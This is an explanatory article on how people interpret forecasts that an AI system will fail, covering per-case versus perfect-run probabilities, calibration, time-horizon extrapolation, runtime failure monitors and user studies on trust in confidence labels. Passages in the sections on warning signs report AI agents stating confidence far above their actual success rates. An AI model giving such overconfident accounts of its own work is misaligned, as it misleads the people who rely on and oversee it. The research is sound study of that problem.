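# How people interpret forecasts that an AI system will fail

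## What a forecast of AI failure says

A forecast of AI failure gives the chance that an AI system will keep working, or go wrong, over a coming stretch of time or number of uses. Nineteenth-century marine and life insurers used reliability theory to set profitable rates, according to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Engineers now apply it to things like fuel pumps and microprocessors. With AI, the forecast often goes to someone who is not an engineer, such as a doctor with a diagnostic aid or a programmer about to hand a repair to a coding agent (an AI system that carries out a task on its own over many steps). That person has to work out how many successes to expect, judge how dependable the system is, and decide when to check its work or take over.

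A forecast that an AI system will fail needs an interval, a set of conditions and an agreed meaning of failure, as well as a probability. These come from the definition of reliability that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes from an international standard, which is the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the definition to the systems behind chatbots, and measures the interval in future tasks instead of hours. For the conditions, it uses an operational profile, which is a probability distribution over the kinds of task that users actually bring, because the same software can be dependable under one pattern of use but not another. Failure is the least precisely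 defined of the three, because a language model has no specification to violate. Evaluators usually use factual errors or departures from an expert's answer instead.

### Twenty cases at 95%

Suppose the supplier of an AI aid forecasts a 95% chance that it will handle any given case correctly, and a user has 20 cases to process, such as scans, invoices or insurance claims. The 95% is the per-case success probability, and the 20 cases are the forecast horizon, which is the period or number of cases that a forecast covers.

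Multiplying the batch size by the success rate gives the expected number of successes, 20 × 0.95 = 19. Over many batches, the aid would average about 19 correct answers per batch, but any one batch can have more or fewer.

The unbroken-run probability is the chance that the aid gets all 20 cases right. The aid gets the first case right with probability 0.95, the first two with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. NIST gives the same rule for hardware, where the reliability of a system of independent components that must all survive is the product of the components' reliabilities. The remaining 64% is the cumulative risk, the chance of at least one failure within the horizon.

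Several failures can matter to a user very differently from one, so it helps to split that 64% into the chance of exactly one failure and the chance of two or more. A single failure can fall on any of the 20 cases, each with a probability of 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹, or just under 2%, so the chance of exactly one failure is about 38%. That leaves about 26% for two or more.

| Failures in 20 cases | Successes | Probability |
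|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 35.8% |
| 1 | 19 | 37.7% |
| 2 | 18 | 18.9% |
| 3 | 17 | 6.0% |
| 4 or more | 16 or fewer | 1.6% |

For n cases with a per-case success probability p, the expected count is np, the unbroken-run probability is pⁿ and the cumulative risk is 1 − pⁿ. Nineteen successes is the most likely single result in the table, but some other result occurs about 62% of the time, and a perfect run is almost as likely as a run with one mistake. All of these results except the average of 19 assume that the cases are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. If failures cluster, the average stays the same but the rest of the table changes.

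The wording of a forecast can leave it unclear which of these quantities it gives. "95% reliable over the next 20 cases" might mean a 95% chance of success on each case, as above, or a 95% chance of no failures in all 20, which would require a per-case success probability of about 99.7%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability in the second way, as the chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure, and treat the per-task failure probability as the special case where that number is one. By their definition, the aid in the example has a reliability of 95% over one case and 36% over 20, and both figures are accurate.

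### How the risk builds up

Hazard is the chance of failing in the next step, given no failure so far. In the example it is 5% at every case. It differs from the chance, calculated at the start, that the first failure will happen on a particular case. For the twentieth case that chance is only about 2%, because the aid must first get through 19 cases without failing. If it does, its chance of failing on the twentieth is still 5%. NIST compares the hazard to a speedometer reading, which applies to the present moment and may change in the next.

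A survival curve plots the probability of an unbroken run against the length of the horizon. For the aid, this probability is 95% for one case, 77% for five, 60% for ten, 36% for 20 and 13% for 40. It falls below 50% at the fourteenth case.

The chance of having made no mistakes falls by the same fraction over each equal run of cases because the hazard, the chance of failing on the next case, is constant. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same model to single long tasks, using the time a human would need for the task in place of the number of cases. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Under a constant hazard, past success also doesn't change the chance of future success. If the aid has just handled 15 cases without a mistake,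 its chance of getting through the next five is 77%, the same as for the first five. Ord presents the model as a rough description of one collection of research and engineering tasks and leaves open how far it holds elsewhere.

Hazard and survival concern only the first failure. NIST reserves the term hazard for items that are not repaired after they fail, and uses a separate measure, the rate of occurrence of failures, for systems that are repaired and reused. Either kind of measure can suit an AI aid, depending on the task. If the 20 cases are separate invoices, a mistake on the sixth spoils only that invoice, so the user mostly cares about the expected count of 19 correct. If they are 20 steps that each build on the last, a mistake on the sixth may ruin everything after it, so the 36% chance of no mistakes matters far more.

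### Calibration

All of this arithmetic assumes that the 95% is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that an AI agent's stated confidence of 80% should go with success 80% of the time. In the example, the aid should be right in about 95% of all the cases to which the supplier attaches a 95%. A forecast for a whole run can be calibrated too. Out of many batches of 20 with a stated 36% chance of a perfect run, about 36% should turn out perfect.

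In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) calls predictions calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. For example, twenty predictions of 0.95 add up to 19, so they are calibrated on a batch with exactly 19 successes. Höltgen stresses that calibration helps a person foresee how many events will happen, but not which ones.

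*Useful Confidence Measures* (2022) points out that a system attaching its average accuracy to every answer would be perfectly calibrated but of no practical use, because the user could not tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. Such a system lacks discrimination, the tendency of correct answers to get higher probabilities than wrong ones. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates what an average leaves out with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can anticipate trouble. Two others show no pattern that a simple rule could capture.

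The chance of a perfect run depends on how the risk of failure is spread across cases, even when the expected number of successes is the same. If an AI aid has an independent 95% chance of getting each of 20 cases right, the expected count is 19 and the chance of a perfect run is 36%. If the aid is certain to get 15 cases right and has an 80% chance on each of the other five, the expected count is still 19, but the chance of a perfect run drops to 33%. If it is certain to get 19 cases right and certain to fail on the other, the expected count is again 19, but a perfect run is impossible.

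### Four percentages that look alike

People who use AI systems see many percentages, but few are forecasts over a future period. The most familiar percentage is probably past accuracy, the share of cases in an earlier set that a system got right. It becomes a forecast only when someone assumes that future cases will resemble those earlier ones.

Single-case confidence is the probability a system gives that one particular answer is right. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a task in which participants had to identify blast cells, a type of immature blood cell. They learned beforehand that the AI was about 94% accurate on similar images. For an individual image, some of them then saw a message such as "86% probability of being a Blast". The 94% is the AI's past accuracy across the whole collection and the 86% is its confidence about one cell, so both can be right.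 *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) observes that overall accuracy gives broad guidance but does not show whether an individual prediction is reliable. This message format can also be misread. "14% probability of being a Blast" would mean that the AI's answer was "not a blast", with 86% confidence, and not that the AI was nearly always wrong.

A system can also forecast its own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ask an AI agent for the probability that an agent built on the same underlying model will complete a whole programming task, including the file edits, commands and tests. They ask before the work starts, at points along the way, and again when the repair is finished. The early estimate is fully a forecast, while the late one is closer to single-case confidence because the work already exists and only its correctness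 is still unknown. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* separates the original task from the task of predicting whether the result will be valid, and notes that a person or a second model can make that prediction instead.

The last kind of percentage is about an event in the world. When a weather system gives a 60% chance of rain, the number is the probability of rain, though it is easy to misread as a grade for the system. If it rains on 60 of 100 such days, the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, so the 40 dry days are not failures of the system.

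*Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses separate programs for the two kinds of forecast. The digital twin, a computer model that runs alongside the system it imitates, forecasts the world by predicting the system's next several states. A monitor estimates the probability that at least one of those predictions will miss by more than a set margin. This probability is a cumulative risk, as in the 20-case example, with a stated horizon and definition of failure.

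### Counting, rating and stepping in

Someone who receives the 95% forecast can respond to it in at least three ways, and researchers have often measured only one of them. One way is to estimate how many of the 20 the aid will get right. The correct answer is 19, which a researcher can compare with people's estimates.

People can also rate a system's reliability, usually on a scale. The rating is a person's own judgment of how dependable the system is, so no calculation yields a right answer. Two people may both expect 19 successes, but one may rate the system six out of seven because 19 is a lot, while the other gives it three because it will probably fail at least once.

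The third response is to act, by letting the system continue, checking its work or taking over. A sensible choice depends on an intervention threshold, the failure probability above which checking or taking over is better than letting the system run. Two users with the same forecast can therefore be right to choose differently, if a mistake would waste a few minutes of one user's time but harm the other user's patient.

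Much of the research describes these responses in terms of trust and reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or letting it continue, whatever the person says about trusting it. Lee and See connect the two with a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this model, an estimated count is a belief. A rating is closer to an attitude, though it probably also reflects some belief about performance, and stepping in is a behaviour.

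People's reliance on an AI system does not always match their forecast of its failures. A person may correctly expect 19 successes in 20 attempts, yet leave the system unsupervised on a task with 20 linked steps because they never considered how likely it was to complete them all without error. People can also make the right decision from an inaccurate forecast. If a check takes ten seconds and a missed error would be disastrous, a person who puts the failure rate at 2% and another who puts it at 20% will both be right to check every case, though neither would predict 19 successes. Reliance also depends on circumstances. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

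## Checking whether the forecast can be trusted

The calculations so far took the 95% as given. Someone has to produce that number by simulating the task, extrapolating from past results, or watching the system for signs of trouble while it works. How far to trust it depends on the method and the forecaster's assumptions.

### Simulating the task in advance

A robot that plans its own route contains a model of its surroundings, so its software can simulate a job before the robot sets off. Factorized machine self-confidence uses such simulations to forecast whether the robot will succeed. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before a pursuer catches it. The software runs the vehicle's plan through the model thousands of times, varying the pursuer's moves at random. In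 each run, the vehicle earns points for arriving and loses them for delay or capture. Someone sets the lowest acceptable total, and the share of runs that reach it is the forecast chance of success.

The number on the user's screen may not be the share of simulations that succeed. The method reports its result on a scale from −1 to 1. In the simplest version, a plan that succeeds in a share p of the simulations gets 2p − 1, so 80% becomes 0.6. The main version also counts how far the runs land above or below the acceptable total. It divides the average surplus by the average shortfall and converts the ratio to the same scale. If half the runs beat the acceptable total by 25 points and half miss it by 5, the ratio is 5 and the score is about 0.67, although the chance of success is 50%. A user who read 0.67 as a 67% chance of success would be too optimistic.

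Running more simulations makes the estimated success rate more precise. If the true rate is 80%, the estimate will usually fall within about 8 percentage points of it with 100 runs, and within about one point with 10,000. But extra runs can't correct a model that leaves out a pothole, so the method includes a separate factor for how well the model fits the world. Other factors cover the quality of the planning software, the match between the robot's objective and the user's wishes, and past experience. Israelsen and colleagues give worked-out calculations only for the simulated outcomes and the planning software. They describe the fit between model and world as one of the harder factors to compute, which is unfortunate, because the simulated success rate depends on it.

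Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave forecasts of this kind to 155 people recruited online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, either steering it by hand or letting it drive itself. Before a task, the software ran 100 simulations and turned the results into one of five confidence grades, from "very bad" to "very good". Participants lost the robot less often when they saw these grades than when they saw none, but they also abandoned more tasks. Another group saw random grades, but the researchers left that group out of the comparison, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the grades being accurate.

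A forecast made before departure can also go out of date. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) adds a trigger for making a new one. The software stores the simulations' predictions for every time step. As the robot moves, the software compares each observation with the stored prediction and calculates a surprise index, which is the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. If the index falls to 0.05 or below, the software simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current position and issues a new forecast.

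The trigger was tested on a simulated robot that had to choose among three delivery points, with 100 attempts under each condition. When the obstacles did not move, the trigger made no difference. When they moved without warning at the tenth step, the robot completed more deliveries with the trigger than with a single forecast at the start. This was a favourable test, since the robot's model matched the simulated world in everything except the obstacles that had moved. The trigger also reacts only to what it monitors, which here was the number of craters and dust zones in view.

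### Extrapolating from task length

Nobody has a simulator for most of the work people give to AI agents, such as repairing software, so forecasters use test results instead. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, timed software engineers on a set of tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent, it then estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which the chance of success falls to 50%. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon.

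Ord's constant-hazard model uses an agent's 50% horizon to forecast its chance of success on a task of any length. If the 50% horizon is T, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T. The longest task the agent can do with a required chance of success p is therefore T × ln p / ln 0.5. For p = 80%, the multiplier is 0.322, so a 50% horizon of 60 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 19 minutes.

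| Required chance of success | Longest task, if the 50% horizon is 60 minutes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |

The best agent in METR's original data, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its measured 80% horizon was 15 minutes, somewhat below the predicted 19, but Ord considers the gap to be within the noise. Across the six agents he plotted, the constant-hazard curve fits about as well as METR's, better for some agents and worse for others, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. He judged the fit from the plots, however, and calls for a formal statistical test.

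The human results fit the model less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but people succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at repairing their own mistakes. The curve may also combine strong and weak engineers. Even if each engineer had a constant hazard, most successes on long tasks would come from the strong ones, so the combined curve would fall more slowly.

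A larger reanalysis casts doubt on task length as a measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, up to Claude Mythos in May 2026. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian let that rate vary, and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is thus a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did, on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the two methods give nearly the same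 results.

Nguyen and Fithian did not test the constant-hazard model, but it is hard to reconcile with a flat stretch, where longer tasks are barely harder. For an agent with a 10-minute horizon, the model gives an 87% chance of success on a 2-minute task and 12.5% on a 30-minute one. If the two tasks are nearly equally hard, the real chances should be close together. The halving rule is probably more reliable for comparing long tasks than short ones like these, and for software than for other work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicts AI success poorly in video understanding, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of jobs. Even within METR's set, the human times for 29% of the tasks are expert estimates, because the timed attempts were missing or unusable.

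### Failures that come together

METR ran each agent several times on the same task. If the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. So a 50% chance of success at a given length largely reflects a mix of tasks that the agent nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails. Retrying a failed task will therefore help less than it would if each attempt were a coin flip.

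Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two other benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. They found that agents often failed tasks they had solved on another run. This is compatible with the earlier finding that outcomes agree more often than task length predicts, because they can still change too often for a user to depend on them.

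Dependence between cases matters even more for a batch. Suppose the supplier of the AI aid in the 20-case example has just installed an update that may contain a fault. The aid gets 90% of cases right if the fault is present and 100% if it isn't, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The chance of success on any one case is still 95%, and the expected number of correct cases is still 19, the average of 18 and 20. But the chance of getting all 20 right is now about 56%, the average of about 12% (0.9²⁰) and 100%, compared with 36% when the cases were independent.

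| Failures in 20 cases | Independent cases at 95% | Equally likely to be a 90% or a 100% performer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 56.1% |
| 1 | 37.7% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 4 or more | 1.6% | 6.6% |

The uncertain aid is more likely than the independent aid to make no mistakes (56% versus 36%), but it is also about four times as likely to make four or more. The uncertain aid is the better choice if a single mistake would ruin the work. The independent aid is safer if the user can absorb one or two mistakes but not four.

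The hazard also starts at 5% and then falls, because each success makes it less likely that the aid has the fault. After 19 cases without a mistake, the aid has only about a 1% chance of failing on the twentieth. Ord points out the same effect in test results that combine tasks with different hazards, where the overall hazard appears to fall as tasks get longer even if it is constant within every task.

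A shared cause of failure makes p vary from one batch to the next, which always raises the chance of a perfect run above 0.95²⁰ if p averages 0.95. This is because the average of p²⁰ is larger than the twentieth power of the average p. Known differences between the cases inside a batch lower the chance, as in the earlier example where five hard cases among 20 reduced it to 33%. If a supplier reports only "95% accurate", the user can't tell which of these situations applies.

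### Warning signs during the task

A forecast can also come from a monitor that watches the system as it runs. *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems* describes one that estimates the risk of a miss in a digital twin's next several predictions. The monitor was trained on many windows of predictions from simulated networks, where the simulator supplies the true states needed to tell which windows contained a miss. It estimates the risk using only information available at the start of each window: recent errors, disagreement among several versions of the twin, and the network's tendency to pass small errors along.

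Information about how errors spread improved detection in networks of linked oscillators. On a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding failures without raising false alarms, the gain was 0.13 on larger networks of a familiar layout and 0.09 on larger networks of an unfamiliar one. The information did not improve detection in networks whose members drift towards agreement, where errors die out. The score depends only on whether riskier forecasts receive higher numbers. A monitor that reported half the true risk would score the same as one that reported the true risk, so a user who plans to step in at a 10% risk needs a separate test of calibration.

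*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent's low confidence early in a task predicts failure at the end. The researchers ran five openly available models on three sets of difficult research questions, most of which required long web searches. There were eight attempts at each question, with up to 80 tool uses per attempt. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

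The main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. None of the signals averaged above 0.60 halfway through the runs, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. The agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85 only after the agent had finished. A trained classifier that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

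An alarm based on the halfway signal would be of little use. Li and colleagues flagged every run with confidence below 90% at that point. This caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with an average failure rate of 62%. The same cut-off at the end of the run caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs were failures. The agents were also badly overconfident. Their stated confidence averaged 77% at halfway, when only 31% of the runs would go on to succeed, and was still 65% at the end.

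The likely reason is that agents change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs switched to a new line of search at least once, and the average run had 8.5 switches. An agent's confidence in a line of search it later drops is only weakly related to whether its final answer is right. The correlation between confidence and success stayed below 0.15 before the last switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 within five steps after it. In command-line programming tasks, where early actions alter files and are harder to abandon, three of the models switched less often and had a higher halfway AUROC, between 0.66 and 0.78. Early forecasts may therefore be more useful for a coding agent than for a research agent.

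These models are not the strongest available. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent releases. On the general assistant tasks, however, the models have not become better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest are worse at it. The study asked for confidence only after the work was finished, so we don't know how well these models would do if asked halfway through.

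### What users do when the confidence is wrong

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured how misleading confidence affects people's decisions. They had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle alone, participants saw an AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was a script that answered half the puzzles correctly, about twice the success rate of people working alone in a pilot study. The label was appropriate on eight puzzles, with high confidence for a correct answer or low confidence for a wrong one. It was misleading on seven and medium on the other five.

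Helpful labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over the participants' first answers, and misleading ones by only 2. Misleading labels made participants more likely to abandon right answers and to leave wrong ones uncorrected. When participants started with the right answer and the AI offered a wrong one, they gave up their own about 32% of the time if the label was high and 12% if it was low. When they started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the right one, they failed to correct it about 86% of the time if the label was low and 35% if it was high. These percentages are converted from the odds that Fregosi and colleagues report.

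The experiment is clear evidence that people follow confidence labels, but weaker evidence about calibration in the forecasting sense. A single answer can't be calibrated, and a calibrated system is sometimes wrong even when its confidence is high. Participants who obeyed every label would have produced much the same pattern. All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

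In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and a percentage confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the truth. For one group, the confidence was informative throughout. Another group saw five confidently wrong answers in a row after the tenth question, followed by 45 answers with informative confidence.

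Those five confidently wrong answers lowered the average bet from 7 cents to 5, and the share of correct judgments from 89% to 78%. Bets had still not recovered by the end, which suggests that a short run of misleading confidence scores can make people ignore reliable ones for a long time. Five correct answers with low confidence reduced bets less. After the disruption, participants earned about 4.0 cents per question if they had seen the confidently wrong answers, 4.2 if they had seen the hesitant correct ones and 5.2 if they had seen neither.

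Warning people that an AI's confidence is miscalibrated does not seem to solve the problem. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants who received this warning understood the miscalibration better, but they trusted the AI less and rejected more of its good advice, even when the AI was underconfident. Their decisions were no better than those of participants in an earlier experiment without the warning. Some designers deliberately alter the probabilities they display to steer users, but they still need to know the true figure.

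All three studies used confidence in single answers, where an error in the stated confidence affects one decision. In a forecast over many cases, the same error compounds. If a supplier states a success rate of 95% for an aid whose true rate is 93%, the expected number of successes in 20 independent cases falls only from 19 to 18.6, but the chance that all 20 succeed falls from 36% to 23%.

### Checks before showing a forecast

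A supplier should therefore test the quantity that users will see. Checking that the aid is right in 95% of cases supports the expected count of 19 correct in a batch of 20, but not the 36% chance of a perfect batch. Testing the 36% requires running whole batches and counting the perfect ones. With 20 batches, chance alone could produce a perfect-batch rate from about 15% to 57%, which is too wide a range to distinguish independent cases from the faulty-update example. With 100 batches, or 2,000 cases, the range narrows to about 27% to 45%.

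The supplier can use the same batches to check whether failures cluster. If cases are independent and each has a 95% chance of success, the variance of the number of failures per batch should be about 0.95 (20 × 0.05 × 0.95). In the faulty-update example it is 1.9, twice as large. If the variance is well above 0.95, the supplier should drop the multiplication rule and report the share of perfect batches it observed. The test batches need to span the updates, sites and types of user that could cause shared failures, since 100 batches from one good week would all look alike.

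If a forecast appears during a task, the supplier should measure its discrimination at the moment when the user will see it, and compare the forecast with quoting the average failure rate. The halfway alarm for research agents would fail this comparison, at 64% against 62%. If the forecast ranks cases well but its percentages are too high or too low, the supplier can rescale them against past results. Li and colleagues note that rescaling leaves the AUROC unchanged as long as it keeps the cases in the same order, so it can fix calibration but can't make an uninformative signal useful.

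The last check is whether the result holds under ordinary changes in use. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as field names and date formats. Most models handled the technical faults well, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. A supplier who tested only one wording would have overestimated how well such a model performs for real users. The researchers also recommend repeating the tests over time, because databases, tools and models change after the forecast is made.

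## Estimating how many successes to expect

No published experiment seems to have shown people a forecast of an AI system's continued success and then measured how many successes they expect, how reliable they rate the system, and whether they decide to step in. Existing studies each measured part of this. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), people saw a robot's own estimate of its success at a household task, such as 8 times out of 10, along with its record on similar tasks, and considered whether they wanted it to do the task at home. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants bet on whether a robot would succeed, watched videos of its attempts, and then judged its future odds. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) focuses on the decision to take over from a simulated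 self-driving car at three levels of accuracy. Most of the useful evidence on how many successes people expect comes from studies of weather forecasts, elections and boxes of marbles.

### What the percentage refers to

People who are comfortable with percentages can still misread a forecast if they are wrong about what the percentage refers to. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens whether that forecast means rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. The last is correct. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, compared with a fifth to a third of the people in each European city. Europeans most often chose 30% of the time, and they most often picked the correct answer as the least appropriate. A few people in New York and Berlin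 thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

Both wrong answers on the list imply that rain is certain. If it will rain for 30% of the time, for example, it will definitely rain. The misreading made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, those who understood the forecast said they would take an umbrella on a one-hour errand once the chance of rain reached 56%, compared with 51% to 54% for the others. People who had spent a larger share of their lives in a country that broadcasts rain probabilities were only slightly more likely to choose the right answer (a correlation of 0.2).

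People can make the same mistake with AI forecasts. An 80% chance that a coding agent will complete a repair leaves a one-in-five chance that the repair fails, perhaps entirely, but a programmer could read it as a promise to complete 80% of the repair. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a similar confusion among patients taking Prozac. Their psychiatrist told them that they had a 30% to 50% chance of a sexual problem, meaning that three to five patients in ten would have one. Many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30% to 50% of their own sexual encounters. In the same way, a 5% failure rate for an AI aid could mean that 5% of customers have a faulty installation or that every customer will see mistakes in 5% of cases. A customer with 20 cases should expect about one mistake under the second reading, but probably none under the first.

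Readers of election forecasts also sometimes confuse a candidate's chance of winning with their share of the vote. The chance of winning is usually more extreme. For example, a candidate with an expected share of 55% and a margin of error of six points has about a 95% chance of winning. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) ran a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans and found that roughly one in ten confused a chance of winning with a share of the vote. People shown a vote share did not make the reverse mistake. Those shown the chance of winning were also more certain that the leader would win than those shown the equivalent vote share and margin of error.

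The expected share of an AI aid's successes is like a candidate's expected vote share, and the chance of a perfect run is like the candidate's chance of winning. Someone who confuses the two, as with election forecasts, would take a 36% chance of a perfect run over 20 cases to mean about 7 successes instead of 19. Graphs of reliability over long horizons could mislead readers in the same way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plot the expected chance of completing a number of future tasks without failure, and the curve drops sharply for every language model as the number of tasks grows. A reader who mistook the vertical axis for accuracy would think that the models get worse with use.

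Some people may treat a percentage as a yes or no. Westwood and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why so many critics accused forecasters of getting the 2016 American election wrong, since an 85% chance of winning sounds like a prediction of victory. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists in Italy turn percentages into "it will rain or it will not rain". Neither remark shows how common this reading is. Someone who hears a 95% chance that an AI system will succeed as "it will work" expects 20 successes in 20 cases and will decide that the forecast was wrong after the first mistake. If the cases are independent and the 95% is accurate, this person will wrongly reject the forecast in 64% of batches of 20, because that is how often at least one mistake occurs.

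### Counting successes

Someone who knows that the 95% applies to each case can calculate the expected count with one multiplication. Estimating the count is harder for people who have to learn the rate by watching. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed students at the University of Basel marbles drawn from coloured boxes and asked how many of the next ten would be solid-coloured rather than striped. Two of the boxes held 95% solid marbles. In the second half of the experiment, after seeing 40 marbles from each box, the students predicted 8.9 and 8.8 solid marbles for these two boxes, where the expected number was 9.5. For a box with 20% solid marbles, they predicted 3.0, where the expected number was 2.

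The predictions therefore tended towards the middle. The same shortfall over 20 cases would give just under 18 successes instead of 19, a small error. Some of it may come from the limits of the answer scale, because 10 is the only guess that is too high for a 95% box, while many guesses are too low. The error should be even smaller for a user who reads "95%" on a screen, because they don't have to estimate the rate.

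However, users may adjust the stated rate to fit their own view of the cases. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which ChatGPT's success on maths problems had no relation to how hard people find them, but participants relied heavily on human difficulty to predict which problems it would solve. A user with 20 easy-looking invoices might therefore expect 20 successes, and a user with 20 awkward ones might expect 15, even if the aid is equally likely to fail on either batch. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), people consistently overestimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. They were judging single answers from the model's ordinary explanations, so the result shows what people assume without a forecast. A good forecast might correct that assumption.

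Counting is harder when a monitor flags some cases as likely failures. Suppose the aid fails on 5% of cases, and the monitor catches every failure but also flags 5% of the correct cases. In 20 cases, the user should expect one failure and about one false alarm, so a flagged case has only about a 51% chance of being a failure. Branch and Hegdé (2023), in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of probability estimation biases*, gave 13 people problems of this form about a computer system that detects breast cancer, including one with these rates. They and earlier researchers found that people often misjudge such probabilities, usually guessing too high when the event is rare.

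The standard explanation is that people neglect the base rate, which here is the 5% of cases that fail. In four experiments, Branch and Hegdé compared the influence of each piece of information and found that no single factor accounted for more than 53% of the variation they could explain. Reminding users of the base rate may therefore correct only part of the error.

### Averaging instead of multiplying

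People can make much larger errors when estimating the chance that every attempt succeeds. Someone who averages twenty success probabilities of 95% gets 95%, but multiplying them gives 36%.

Nilsson and colleagues tested a version of averaging that gives extra weight to the lower probability. For two events, it estimates the chance that both occur as β times the lower probability plus 1 − β times the higher one, where β lies between 0.5 and 1. They set β at 0.8, which earlier research supported. For two boxes with 50% and 80% solid marbles, the formula gives a 56% chance of drawing a solid marble from both, while multiplication gives 40%. The formula's result is never below the lower of the two probabilities, although the true chance that two uncertain, independent events both occur always is. If an AI aid has a 95% success rate on every case, the formula gives a 95% chance that it succeeds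 in both of two cases, for any value of β.

In the first experiment, 29 students, most of whom had taken a statistics course, estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes, and earned more for accurate answers. On average, their estimates were 3 or 4 percentage points too high for single draws and 17 or 18 points too high for pairs. About half of the estimates for pairs were higher than the student's own estimate for one of the two draws, which breaks a basic rule of probability. Seeing more marbles helped the students rank the pairs from likely to unlikely but did not reduce the overestimation. Among students who gave consistent answers, averaging the two single-draw estimates predicted the pair estimates better than multiplying them for 14 out of 19 in the first half and 13 out of 21 in the second, though the second result could be due to chance.

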